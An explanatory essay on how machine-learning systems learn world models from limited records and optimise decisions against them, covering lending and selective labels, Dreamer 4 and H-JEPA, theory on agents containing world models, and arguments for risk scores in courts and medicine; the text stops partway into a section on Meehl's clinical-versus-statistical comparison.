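# How machine-learning systems learn world models from limited observations and optimise decisions against them

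## Models, policies and the records they are learned from

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given the present situation and an action. A robotics team might fit one to recordings of a robot arm pushing cups around a table. A bank can fit a far simpler one to its old loan files. Either can use its model to compare actions without trying them, and take the one with the best predicted result.

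The records a model is learned from cover only part of the world and include only what someone happened to record about it, so the model is accurate in some situations and badly wrong in others. A search for the best-scoring action covers all of these situations, and it can settle on actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them. Researchers call this model exploitation.

The phrase "world model" goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality, according to *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds such systems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds the phrase now applied to models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. The survey *World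 Model for Robot Learning* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which producing plausible future video is not enough, because a controller can do little with a predicted future that ignores its actions. The stricter definition is the useful one for making decisions, and it covers a bank's small model as well as the huge ones that companies train on video.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual notation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the textbook version. A state, *s*, is a description of the situation at one moment. An action, *a*, is what the decision-maker does in it. The world then moves to a next state, *s′*, with probability

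P(*s′* | *s*, *a*),

which reads "the probability of the next state, given the state and the action". The decision-maker also receives a reward, r(*s*, *a*), a number for how good that step was. An outcome is the part of what follows that somebody cares about, such as whether a borrower repaid. The true P belongs to the world and nobody has a copy of it. A world model is an estimate.

This notation rests on the assumption that, given the present state, earlier history adds nothing to the forecast. That may be harmless when the state is a full description of the world, but as World Labs point out, no agent ever has one. It has only partial observations. A camera records only what is in its field of view, and a loan form records only a few facts about the applicant.

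A policy, π, is a rule that maps what is known about a situation or person to an action. It may be deterministic or it may give each action a probability. The standard measure of how good a policy is, the expected discounted return, adds up its rewards over time:

J(π) = E[ r(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ r(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ² r(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … ]

E is the average over the randomness in both the world and the policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now.

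Calculating J(π) exactly requires the true P, but a world model gives an estimate. From a starting state, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and the process repeats from that prediction. The resulting sequence is a rollout, which the survey *World Models* (2026) calls an "imagined rollout". Averaging the discounted rewards over many rollouts gives the policy's score in the model, which can differ from its score in the world.

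A risk score is a world model cut down to one step. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write X for the recorded facts about a person, D for the decision and Y for the outcome, and define the risk as

R(*x*) = P(Y = 1 | X = *x*).

In such a score, the recorded facts X replace the state, the next state is reduced to a yes-or-no outcome Y, and there is only one step, so there is nothing to discount. The score also leaves out the decision D. A proper world model would contain P(Y = 1 | X = *x*, D = *d*), a separate probability for each possible decision. Without D, the score averages over the decisions people made in similar cases in the past. If doctors have always treated a certain kind of patient promptly, few of those patients may have died, and their score may be low because of the treatment. Liu and colleagues warn that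 such scores become unreliable when the past interventions change.

An organisation usually turns a score into a policy by choosing a threshold *t* and acting when R(*x*) exceeds it. It may set *t* according to its budget, which might limit the number of places on a programme, or by weighing the harm of acting when it shouldn't against the harm of not acting when it should.

### Recording, fitting, choosing

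Three separate pieces of work lie behind any such policy, and people often talk about them as if they were one.

The behaviour policy is the rule or habit that chose the actions in the recorded data. It may belong to a person, a program or a mixture of many people over many years, and often nobody can write it down. *D4RL* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets for learning from fixed records, treats the behaviour policy as unknown. The policy still has a large influence, because it determines which combinations of situation and action appear in the records. Such data are observational, meaning that nobody assigned the actions by experiment.

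The modeller then picks a family of formulas and adjusts the parameters to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Where a combination appears often in the records, the fit rests on evidence. The model also returns a number for combinations that never appear, but that number depends on the shape of the formula and on other recorded cases. Zhu describes how a series of observations and actions can train either a model of what happened next or a model of what the human operator did. The second is not a world model. Training a model to copy the operator is called behaviour cloning, and it has no explicit mechanism for doing better than the person it copies.

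The system chooses a policy only after fitting the model, by searching for the one that scores best in it. In the simple version, which Liu and colleagues call a "plug-in" strategy, the system estimates the probabilities, puts them into the objective as though they were true, and optimises. This is the best possible procedure when the probabilities are true, but Liu and colleagues add that true probabilities are typically unattainable in real prediction.

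Distinguishing between the records, the model and the policy helps trace an error to its origin. A more powerful search for a policy cannot supply data missing from the records, and it may well select a policy that leads to situations they don't cover. A good test result for the fitted model is weak evidence against such errors if the test cases came from the same records, because they have the same gaps.

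Ordinary reinforcement learning partly remedies over-optimistic predictions because the new policy's actions produce new records, which soon test those predictions against actual outcomes. Levine and colleagues contrast this with the offline setting, where someone collects the data once and the policy is deployed only after training is over. An institution working from its old case files is in the offline setting.

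### A lender with 10,000 applicants

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications for the same one-year loan. Its loan officers approve 6,000 and refuse 4,000. Of the 6,000 approved, 600 (10%) default. Nobody knows how many of the 4,000 refused would have defaulted. The application form records income, postcode and past borrowing, and the lender uses these as proxies for ability and willingness to repay, which no form measures.

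The state is the applicant's circumstances, the action is to approve or refuse, and the outcome is repayment or default. The behaviour policy is the way the officers decided. If a repaid loan earns £100, a default costs £400 and a refusal earns nothing, the officers' 5,400 repaid loans and 600 defaults earned a total reward of £540,000 less £240,000, or £300,000.

The lender fits a risk score to the 6,000 files and looks for a better policy. If *p* is an applicant's probability of default, approval is worth £100 × (1 − *p*) − £400 × *p* on average, which simplifies to £100 − £500*p*. This is positive when *p* is below 20%, so the best policy in the model is to approve everyone whose predicted probability of default is under 20%.

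Some of the 4,000 refused applicants will clear that bar. Suppose 1,000 do, each with a predicted default rate of 15%. The model predicts a profit of £25 on each, or £25,000 in total. If their true default rate is 35%, the lender loses £75 on each, or £75,000. The lender cannot tell from its files whether to expect the profit or the loss, because none of the 1,000 has a repayment record and the files only narrow the default rate across all 10,000 applicants to a wide range.

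### Four sources of blind spots

A blind spot is a situation, action or variable for which the data are missing or misleading, so the model has no sound basis for predictions about it. The blind spots in the lender's file have four origins.

**Thin coverage.** Perhaps only 12 of the 6,000 approved applicants combine a low income, a particular postcode and no past borrowing. One default more or less among them changes the observed rate by about eight percentage points. If no approved applicant has this combination, the score for the next applicant who does is based entirely on people who differ from them. Statisticians call the requirement overlap, meaning that for every combination of recorded facts that occurs, each decision must have had some real chance of being made. Automated approval quickly violates this requirement. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024)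 simulated a lender that approves applicants by score, retrains on the loans it approved and repeats this 500 times. A whole range of values for one feature never appeared among the accepted applicants, although the applicant population was most concentrated in that range.

A model can learn the wrong lesson from past decisions when the data omit something that influenced them. D'Amour (2025), who consulted for a microlending company as a graduate student, notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that human decisions may draw on "intangibles" that never reach the data. Suppose loan officers approve low-income applicants only when a relative has offered to help with the payments, and those borrowers repay well. If the file has no column for the relative, a model fitted to it will rate low-income applicants as safe in general. The relative's help is a confounder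 because it influenced both the recorded action and the outcome. Ten times as many records without that column would give the same wrong answer with more apparent precision. The omitted fact can also count against an applicant. Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants whom the scorecard favours but staff refuse by hand over a county court judgment, which the scorecard may not include.

**A proxy that differs from the target.** A proxy is a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y\* for what people care about and Y for what is in the data. Their examples include loan default as a proxy for creditworthiness, re-arrest for recidivism and cost of care for medical need. The lender's default column does not distinguish a borrower who could pay but refused from one whose employer went bankrupt. The definition of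 default adds further distortion. The real lender that Kozodoi and colleagues studied counted a loan as bad after three consecutive months of delinquency, which would include someone who caught up in the fourth. Inputs can also be proxies, as postcode is here. A model can predict Y perfectly and still be wrong about Y\*, and held-out test data will not reveal the gap because nobody has observed Y\*.

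**Outcomes hidden by earlier decisions.** The lender sees repayment only where it lent. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem selective labels in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) and illustrated it with bail: a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that defendant. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, financial auditing and wildlife conservation. As D'Amour explains, the repayment record shows whether a new system is right to refuse someone the officers approved, but not whether it is right to approve someone they refused, because that person never received a loan. A lender that wants to extend credit to more people needs to know how those refused applicants would have repaid.

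How much the hidden outcomes matter depends on why they are hidden. If the officers used only the form, then among applicants with identical forms the approved can stand in for the refused, provided some were approved. If the officers also used something off the form, the two groups may differ even when their forms match. The first case is easier, but it still causes problems. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail on selective labels even when every relevant variable is recorded. One such correction gives extra weight to the approved applicants who most resemble the refused, but if officers consistently refuse a certain kind of applicant, there are no similar approved applicants to weight.

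Lenders seldom approve loans at random, but the invented lender has a real counterpart in Monedo, a company making small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, and Kozodoi and colleagues obtained the results. In the random group, 66% turned out bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants the company had accepted in its normal business. A forecast for all applicants based on the normally accepted loans would have been far too optimistic.

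The size of that gap needs careful interpretation, because the random group cannot be a straightforward sample of the applicants in the dataset. Even if all 18,047 refused applicants had defaulted, the default rate across accepted and refused applicants would be only 58%, below the random group's 66%. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the dataset contains too few refusals. Monedo accepted about 69% of the applicants in it, but the paper reports historical acceptance rates between 20% and 40%. At those rates, a 66% default rate is quite possible.

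### Positions and disputed questions

People who build, use and study these systems disagree about when to trust their decisions. Some would learn a world model and optimise inside it. Some defend basing decisions about people on learned scores. A more cautious group would restrict decisions to what the data cover. Others hold that records cannot show what an action would do, and still others object to optimising predictions about individual people. They disagree on five questions: whether a system can detect where its own model is wrong, whether anyone can correct for proxies and missing outcomes, whether anyone can judge a policy before using it, whether a more accurate model gives better decisions, and whether the model stays accurate once decisions are based on it.

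## The case for learning a world model and optimising inside it

People favour learning a world model and optimising inside it partly because real trials are risky and slow. A half-trained robot drops things and may hit someone, and each attempt takes as long as the movement itself. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) argue that running partly trained policies on physical robots is often infeasible because someone has to ensure safety, reset the scene and supply rewards in real time. They prefer to learn a world model from recordings and let the agent practise inside it.

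Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the company AMI Labs, puts more weight on the speed of learning. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2022) complained that reinforcement learning needs too many trials, and asked how teenagers can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. He wants machines to learn predictive models first, without training for a particular task, and then to plan with them. Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a source of unlimited training environments for future agents. The model turns a single image into a playable 3D scene. World Labs adds that a simulator can stage scenarios that would be dangerous, expensive or impossible to run in reality.

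A world model can also learn from video with or without a record of the actions behind it, whereas behaviour cloning needs those actions, or at least good guesses at them. The internet is full of video, but recordings that include the actions are scarce, because someone has to wear motion-capture gear or let a robot learn by trial and error on a real production line, according to Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026).

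### Building the model

A single video frame of 640 by 360 pixels holds about 690,000 numbers, which is a lot to predict at every step of a search. So the first component is an encoder, E, a neural network that squeezes the observation *o*ₜ into a much shorter list of numbers called a latent code:

*z*ₜ = E(*o*ₜ).

Researchers disagree about what the code should keep. In Dreamer 4, the agent that Hafner and colleagues built, a second network has to rebuild the frame from the code. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is

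L_code = MSE + 0.2 × LPIPS.

MSE is the mean squared error across pixels. LPIPS compares an image-recognition network's representations of the two images, which is closer to how similar they look to a person. During training, Hafner and colleagues also hide a random share of each image, up to 90%, so the encoder has to infer what is missing. They found this made the model's later videos more spatially consistent.

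LeCun (2026) objects that a model of this kind must predict every detail in the data, including details that nobody could forecast. The alternative, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has no decoder and is trained only to make the next code predictable, so the code can omit details such as the fluttering of leaves.

The second component is the dynamics model, F, which takes the codes and actions so far and predicts the next code. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, a paper from AMI Labs and several universities, use the plain version of the loss:

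L_pred = average over *t* of ‖F(*z*₁…*z*ₜ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ) − *z*ₜ₊₁‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted code and the actual one. There is an easy way to cheat here. An encoder that gives every frame the same code makes the next code perfectly predictable, and the loss falls to zero. Researchers call this collapse. Hafner and colleagues avoid it by training the encoder on reconstruction and then freezing it. Zhang and colleagues, who train encoder and dynamics together, add a penalty named SIGReg that grows as the codes depart from an even, bell-shaped cloud:

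L = L_pred + λ × SIGReg(*Z*),

where *Z* is a batch of codes and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Training can fail even with the penalty. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on DROID, a collection of real robot-arm recordings in which the room, lighting and objects change from clip to clip. The codes identified the room and left out the robot. Because the room doesn't change within a clip, its code is easy to predict without knowing any actions, but it is useless for planning, and the planning score was zero. To fix this, they added another loss, ‖I(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₁) − *a*ₜ‖², which trains a second network, I, to predict the action from two consecutive codes, so the codes have to keep whatever the action changed.

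Squared error has a different weakness when the future is uncertain. If a ball may roll left or right, the guess with the lowest average squared error puts it in the middle, where it will never be. Dreamer 4 draws a sample from the possible futures instead, by a method related to the one behind image generators. Training mixes the true next code *z*₁ with random noise *z*₀,

*z̃* = (1 − τ)*z*₀ + τ*z*₁,

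and the network must recover *z*₁ from the mixture. To predict, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in stages. Hafner and colleagues also train it so that one long stage gives the same result as two short ones, which brings the work down to four passes per frame, where typical diffusion models take 64 or more. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a JEPA that likewise outputs a range of futures, though its developers have so far tested it only in theory and on toy problems.

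The third component predicts reward. If *h*ₜ is the network's summary of events up to time *t*, Dreamer 4's reward loss is

L_reward = −Σ ln p(*r*ₜ₊ₙ | *h*ₜ), for *n* from 0 to 8,

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the rewards that actually followed. Zhang and colleagues do without rewards. Their user supplies a picture of the goal, the encoder turns it into a code *g*, and the planner tries to make the last predicted code land as near to *g* as possible.

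Hafner and colleagues took a precaution relevant to model exploitation. In the later phases of training, they filled half of each batch with recordings in which the player completed a task, but they did not train the dynamics on that half. This was "to avoid optimistic generations", since a model fitted mainly to successes would predict success whatever the agent did.

### Searching for actions, or training a policy

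With the three components in place, a system can plan at the moment of decision. Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup to a mark and the planner looks ten moves ahead. The cross-entropy method, a standard way to do this, draws perhaps 500 random sequences of ten moves, rolls each one out in the model and scores the result. It keeps the best 50, adjusts the centre and spread of its random draws to match them, and draws 500 more. After a few rounds, say five, the arm makes the first move of the best sequence, the camera takes a new picture and the planner starts again. Replanning limits how far the rollout's errors can build up, because each new picture replaces a predicted observation with a real one. Model exploitation remains a danger, since the planner still picks the highest-scoring of 2,500 sequences over the five rounds.

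Planning like this is slow. *From Generation to Simulation* reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, an earlier JEPA planner, takes about 16 seconds per action, while a comparable planner that generates pixels takes about four minutes. According to *FF-JEPA* (2026), the cross-entropy method also works badly for tasks with a long horizon. Zhang and colleagues search by gradient descent. Because the model is a formula, they can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the score, then nudge all the actions in the direction that improves it.

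The other option is to train a policy inside the model beforehand, so that it can act at once when the time comes. Dreamer 4 does this, and Hafner and colleagues call it imagination training. Each rollout starts from a moment in the recordings, and the reward predictor scores every step. Rollouts have to stop somewhere, so a further network, the value head, estimates the discounted reward still to come, written *v*ₜ. Leaving aside a factor that ends the sum when an episode ends, the return at each step is

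*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ[(1 − λ)*v*ₜ + λ*R*ₜ₊₁].

Here λ, which has nothing to do with the penalty weight above, sets how far to rely on the rest of the rollout and how far on the value head's estimate. The difference *A*ₜ = *R*ₜ − *v*ₜ is positive when things went better than the value head expected. Training then minimises

L_policy = ½ × (average of ln π(*a* | *s*) where *A* < 0) − ½ × (average of ln π(*a* | *s*) where *A* ≥ 0) + 0.3 × KL[π ‖ π_prior].

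This makes actions that turned out worse than expected less probable and those that turned out better more probable. The last term measures how far the policy has moved from π_prior, a frozen copy of the policy that Hafner and colleagues had first cloned from human players. They include it to keep the policy within "the space of reasonable behaviors". So even in the best-known recent case of optimising inside a learned model, the policy is penalised for departing from what people did in the recordings. This is a partial concession to the researchers who would restrict decisions to what the data cover.

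Both approaches date back to at least 1990. That year Richard Sutton proposed Dyna, an agent that learned from each real step and then ran extra practice steps in a model fitted to its experience. Jürgen Schmidhuber also trained one recurrent network to predict the results of actions and a second network to act, passing error signals back through the first. PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011, used a statistical model whose predictions become less certain further from the data, and carried that uncertainty through every rollout. It learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from about 20 seconds of trials. According to a researcher in Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a 2018 experiment by David Ha and Schmidhuber popularised the term "world model".

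### Dreamer 4 and the diamond

Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 the task of obtaining a diamond in the video game Minecraft, with only the screen's pixels as input and only mouse and keyboard actions as output. The player has to gather wood, make tools, use them to make better tools and dig. This takes an experienced human about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes agents trained with an earlier version of Dreamer that found diamonds without any human data, but they had 100 million steps of live play. Dreamer 4 learned offline, without live play, from 2,541 hours of recordings by paid players. The recordings included video, mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events from which the researchers derived rewards for 20 tasks.

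Dreamer 4 was tested in 1,000 one-hour games, each starting in a new random world with no items. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it obtained a diamond in seven games (0.7%). No earlier agent had obtained a diamond after learning only from recordings. OpenAI's VPT, which had learned to copy players from 270,000 hours of YouTube video labelled with machine-guessed actions, mostly got no further than sticks, which it made in 53% of games. A stronger rival, built by training the general vision-language model Gemma 3 to copy the paid players, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

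A more informative comparison is with Dreamer 4 before imagination training, when its policy was still a clone built on the world model's codes. That version already did better than the clone built on Gemma 3, so the network had learned something useful for acting by predicting video. Practising in the model then raised the success rate further, especially for harder items, and helped the agent reach each milestone sooner. These gains are direct evidence for optimising inside a model, because the recordings and the codes did not change.

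Two features of the set-up made the task easier than it sounds. First, a fixed sequence of prompts led the agent from one task to the next, so it did not have to work out the route to a diamond. It could hardly have done so with a discount factor of 0.997, which halves a reward's weight every 231 steps, or about 12 seconds of play. A diamond 24,000 steps away would have almost no weight. Second, Minecraft has the same rules in every world, so 2,541 hours of other people's games are about as relevant as records can be.

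Dreamer 4's diamond run had the actions for the full dataset. The often-repeated claim that it needed only a few hours of labelled actions comes from a separate experiment, in which Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but withheld most of the actions. They measured how closely its predictions 16 steps ahead matched the real footage, on a scale where a model trained with no actions scored 0% and one trained with all of them scored 100%. Ten hours of actions gave 53% on a pixel-by-pixel measure and 75% on a measure of image structure, and 100 hours gave 85% and 100%. They also gave a model actions only from the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape, and it scored 76% and 80% when tested on two stranger regions that it had seen only in unlabelled video. These results support the hope of learning mostly from unlabelled video, although matching footage over 16 steps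 is a much easier test than getting a diamond.

Hafner and colleagues also let a person play inside Dreamer 4's world model, which tests it on sequences of actions that appear in no recording. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as digging a pit or placing a boat and riding it. In the best earlier Minecraft model, the player could complete only five, and the model tended to fill in large structures after the player placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4 still has only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the inventory sometimes change by themselves.

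### Planning in layers

Planning further ahead is harder because prediction errors carry over from each step to the next and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options per move, there are ten billion plans of ten moves and 10²⁰ of twenty. H-JEPA, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, addresses both problems by stacking several JEPAs. Each level has its own codes, and each of its steps covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. The top level makes a short, coarse plan towards the goal. The first predicted state in that plan becomes the target for the level below, which plans in finer steps, and so on down to the bottom level, which chooses the actual movements.

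The main result comes from Visual AntMaze, a simulation in which a four-legged robot must walk through a maze using a camera view. A three-level H-JEPA succeeded in 73% of the tasks, compared with 18% for a single-level planner, and used less computation. Its higher levels kept the robot's position but not the pose of its legs. The legs swing back and forth many times while the body crosses a corridor, so their position is nearly unpredictable over a long step, and the loss favours discarding it. At the bottom level, nearly every place far from the goal looked equally far away, so the planner could not tell which moves would bring the robot closer.

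Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the system produced the gain. When they kept the single-level planner and changed only how it measured distance to the goal, using a higher level's codes, the three-level model reached at most 22%. A competing model with three timescales but one shared set of codes had a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate. Reaching 73% apparently requires both the intermediate targets and the separate codes.

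On Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block, adding a third level made performance worse. Zhang and colleagues say the likely cause is too little training data. A three-level model needs longer training clips, and many Push-T recordings are too short, so it was trained on only 58% of the transitions available to a single-level model. A four-level model was trained on 14%. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) shows the same decline, with success on Push-T under gradient-descent planning falling from 41% at two levels to 15% at three and 0.1% at four. That work also combines the two ways of optimising, by training networks to propose good actions at each level of a frozen model. With three levels, this raised success in the maze from 59% to 81%. The 59% came from gradient-descent planning, as did Zhang and colleagues' 73%, so success rates in the maze evidently depend a good deal on the details of the test.

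None of these results involves controlling a physical robot. On the DROID recordings, Zhang and colleagues found that the arm paths H-JEPA planned were closer to the human operator's than those planned by a single-level model. No robot carried out the plans, so H-JEPA never had to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues name control of a physical robot as the next test.

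### Renderers, simulators and planners

World Labs sort world models by their output. A renderer produces pixels for people to look at, and its makers judge it by how good those pixels look. World Labs give the example of a drone shot over a city whose buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when the viewer tries to drive between them. A simulator produces the state of the world, with geometry that holds up under inspection and objects that obey physics, so that a program can calculate with it. A planner takes an observation and a goal and produces an action. World Labs consider the simulator the most consequential of the three, though they have a commercial interest in that ranking because their business is building worlds. On planners, they acknowledge that almost all the impressive robot demonstrations of the past two years took place in tightly controlled laboratories, with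 few objects and short tasks.

The categories overlap, as World Labs acknowledges. H-JEPA plans without generating images, while Dreamer 4 can show its predictions as images. One network in Dreamer 4 also handles frames, actions, rewards and values, which resembles the merger of world model and policy that Zhu describes.

Genie 4, which Google DeepMind released on 27 October 2026, is harder to classify. It generates a scene with sound from a text description or an image, and a user can move around in it and change events by typing. World Labs classed its predecessor, Genie 3, as a renderer. Hafner and colleagues could not test Genie 3 on their Minecraft tasks because it accepted only camera movements and one all-purpose "interact" button. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Genie 4 went first to a few trusted testers. The company has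 since opened it to some subscribers and to developers.

Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes the model as a place where agents could learn new skills and as an "infinite playground for robotics simulations". In its robotics example, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the scene. A caption does not specify the forces in a robot's joints, and a video generator may well show a step succeeding because the caption describes it. Google DeepMind also says that the model supports about a minute of continuous interaction, that objects can drift or change, and that simulating several agents acting on one another remains a research problem. The company presents agent training as a future application and gives no figures for how an agent trained in Genie 4 performs outside it.

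### Does a capable agent need a world model?

A "model-free" agent learns directly which actions work, without training a network to predict the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind has still learned a world model, in the sense that one can recover the world's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

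They assume a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state in full and its policy is deterministic. People can give it goals made of up to *n* steps in order, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and can join goals with "or". For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The number δ is thus a form of regret. Under these conditions, there is an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, computed from the policy alone, with

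|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals involving a state *s*, an action *a* and a possible result *s′*. Both goals require it to return to *s* 100 times and take *a* each time. It achieves the first goal if *s′* follows at most *r* times, and the second if *s′* follows more than *r* times. Its opening move shows which goal it has chosen. A good agent chooses the second goal when *r* is 0 and the first when *r* is 100. If it switches when *r* is about 30, then *s′* must follow with a probability of about 30%, because an agent without this information somewhere in its policy would switch at the wrong value of *r*. Repeating the procedure for every combination of *s*, *a* and *s′* recovers the whole transition function.

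With *n* at 101 and δ at 0.1, the bound limits the error to at most about 7 percentage points for a transition with a probability of 50%, and at most 1.5 points for one with a probability of 1%. Because 1.5 points is more than the 1% probability itself, an agent could meet the conditions and still treat that event as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent need not have learned some rare transitions. For a lender or a hospital, rare transitions may be the most damaging.

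They also ran the procedure on agents in a random world of 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem does not extend to agents that are optimal only for immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it can choose the best action for a single step without estimating how likely any outcome is. Approving or refusing a one-year loan is close to this case, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a lender with a good record has a good model of its borrowers.

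*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, allowing agents that randomise and agents that do not see the full state. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes finds the extension to hidden states somewhat counterintuitive, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states, and the best way to pursue them is to make one informed choice at the start and then wander at random. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

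Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents and that this favours building explicit world models. The first conclusion follows, given their definition of a general agent, but the second is a judgement about engineering. If a model-free agent acquires a world model as it becomes general, a developer could equally take that as a reason not to train one separately. As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem also does not show whether the agent uses its model to plan.

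Richens and colleagues also reason in the opposite direction from the one a builder needs. They start with an agent known to succeed at a wide range of goals and deduce that its policy contains an accurate model. Someone with a fixed set of recordings starts with a model and wants to know whether a policy optimised in it will succeed. Richens and colleagues conclude that where nobody can feasibly learn the dynamics in advance, nothing guarantees success on long tasks and the agent will have to do some of its learning in the real world.

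## The case for basing decisions about people on learned scores

A court that refuses to use risk scores must still decide whom to jail before trial, so defenders of scores start with how well officials decide without them. Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that a Colombian asylum applicant in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. The court assigned cases largely at random, so differences between applicants can hardly explain such a wide gap. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* proposes another test and illustrates it with half a million US asylum decisions. If a statistician can predict the ruling before the judge has heard the case, the hearing probably had little effect on it.

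Officials' reasons are also hard to inspect. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, points out that a judge may react to a defendant's demeanour, which makes it unclear how the judge decided and whether the next defendant will be treated the same way. A model returns the same score for the same facts, and anyone with access to it can change one fact and see how that affects the score.

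Fitting a model can also expose bad criteria that officials already use. One question in New York City's old release tool was whether the defendant expected someone to come to the arraignment. The University of Chicago's Crime Lab analysed records from more than 1.6 million arrests and found that the answer predicted nothing, according to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, from the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice. Defendants who gave a phone number and an address were more likely to turn up in court.

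A consistent score can still make the same error repeatedly, and a score that doesn't account for the action being considered may not predict what the decision depends on.

### Decisions that need only a forecast

In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that some decisions can be made without estimating what the action would do. They imagine two policymakers. One faces a drought and is considering a rain dance, so needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The other has seen clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work, and needs to know only the chance of rain, because umbrellas don't affect the weather.

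Let *u* be the payoff, which depends on both the decision D and the outcome Y. Doing slightly more of D changes the payoff by

d*u*/dD = ∂*u*/∂D + (∂*u*/∂Y × ∂Y/∂D).

The first term is the direct value of the action. It depends on Y, because an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so estimating it requires a forecast. The second term is the value of the action's effect on Y, which requires causal inference to estimate. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂D is zero and the second term disappears. The first term disappears for a rain dance, which has no value here except through rain. A prediction policy problem is a decision in which only the first term matters.

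So the argument holds when the action does not affect the predicted outcome and the decision-maker knows how valuable the action is under each outcome. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the economist Susan Athey adds a third condition, that the environment is stable. When all three conditions hold, the score only has to be accurate, and its inputs need not cause the outcome.

Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year has gone through the pain for nothing. They fitted a model to 65,395 operations and tested it on another 32,695. About 4.2% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 43.5% of the 1% the model ranked as riskiest. (The paper's text gives 56%, but 43.5% fits its statement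 that this group accounts for a tenth of the futile operations.) The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them, which would make ∂Y/∂D nonzero.

They then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to eligible patients of median risk. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, or nearly four for every futile operation avoided. Even with an accurate forecast, people still have to judge whether this is a good trade.

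The umbrella argument applies to bail if the model predicts the probability that a defendant would fail to appear *if released*. The judge's decision changes the outcome, since a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, but it does not change that probability, and the effect of detention is already known. Court records are suitable data for this prediction because a model fitted to the released defendants estimates P(Y = 1 | X = *x*, D = release).

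Laufer (2019), in *Compounding Injustice*, objects to comparing prison decisions with the decision to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. Using court dockets from Philadelphia, Laufer found evidence that incarceration raises the chance of later convictions, even after allowing for known risk factors. The finding concerns prison sentences, and a confounder missing from the dockets might explain it. But if jail before trial has a similar effect, a judge who relies on the forecast alone will miss part of the harm of detaining someone.

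### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula forecasts better from the same facts about a person. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* defines the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion, and the mechanical method as a formal procedure such as an equation.

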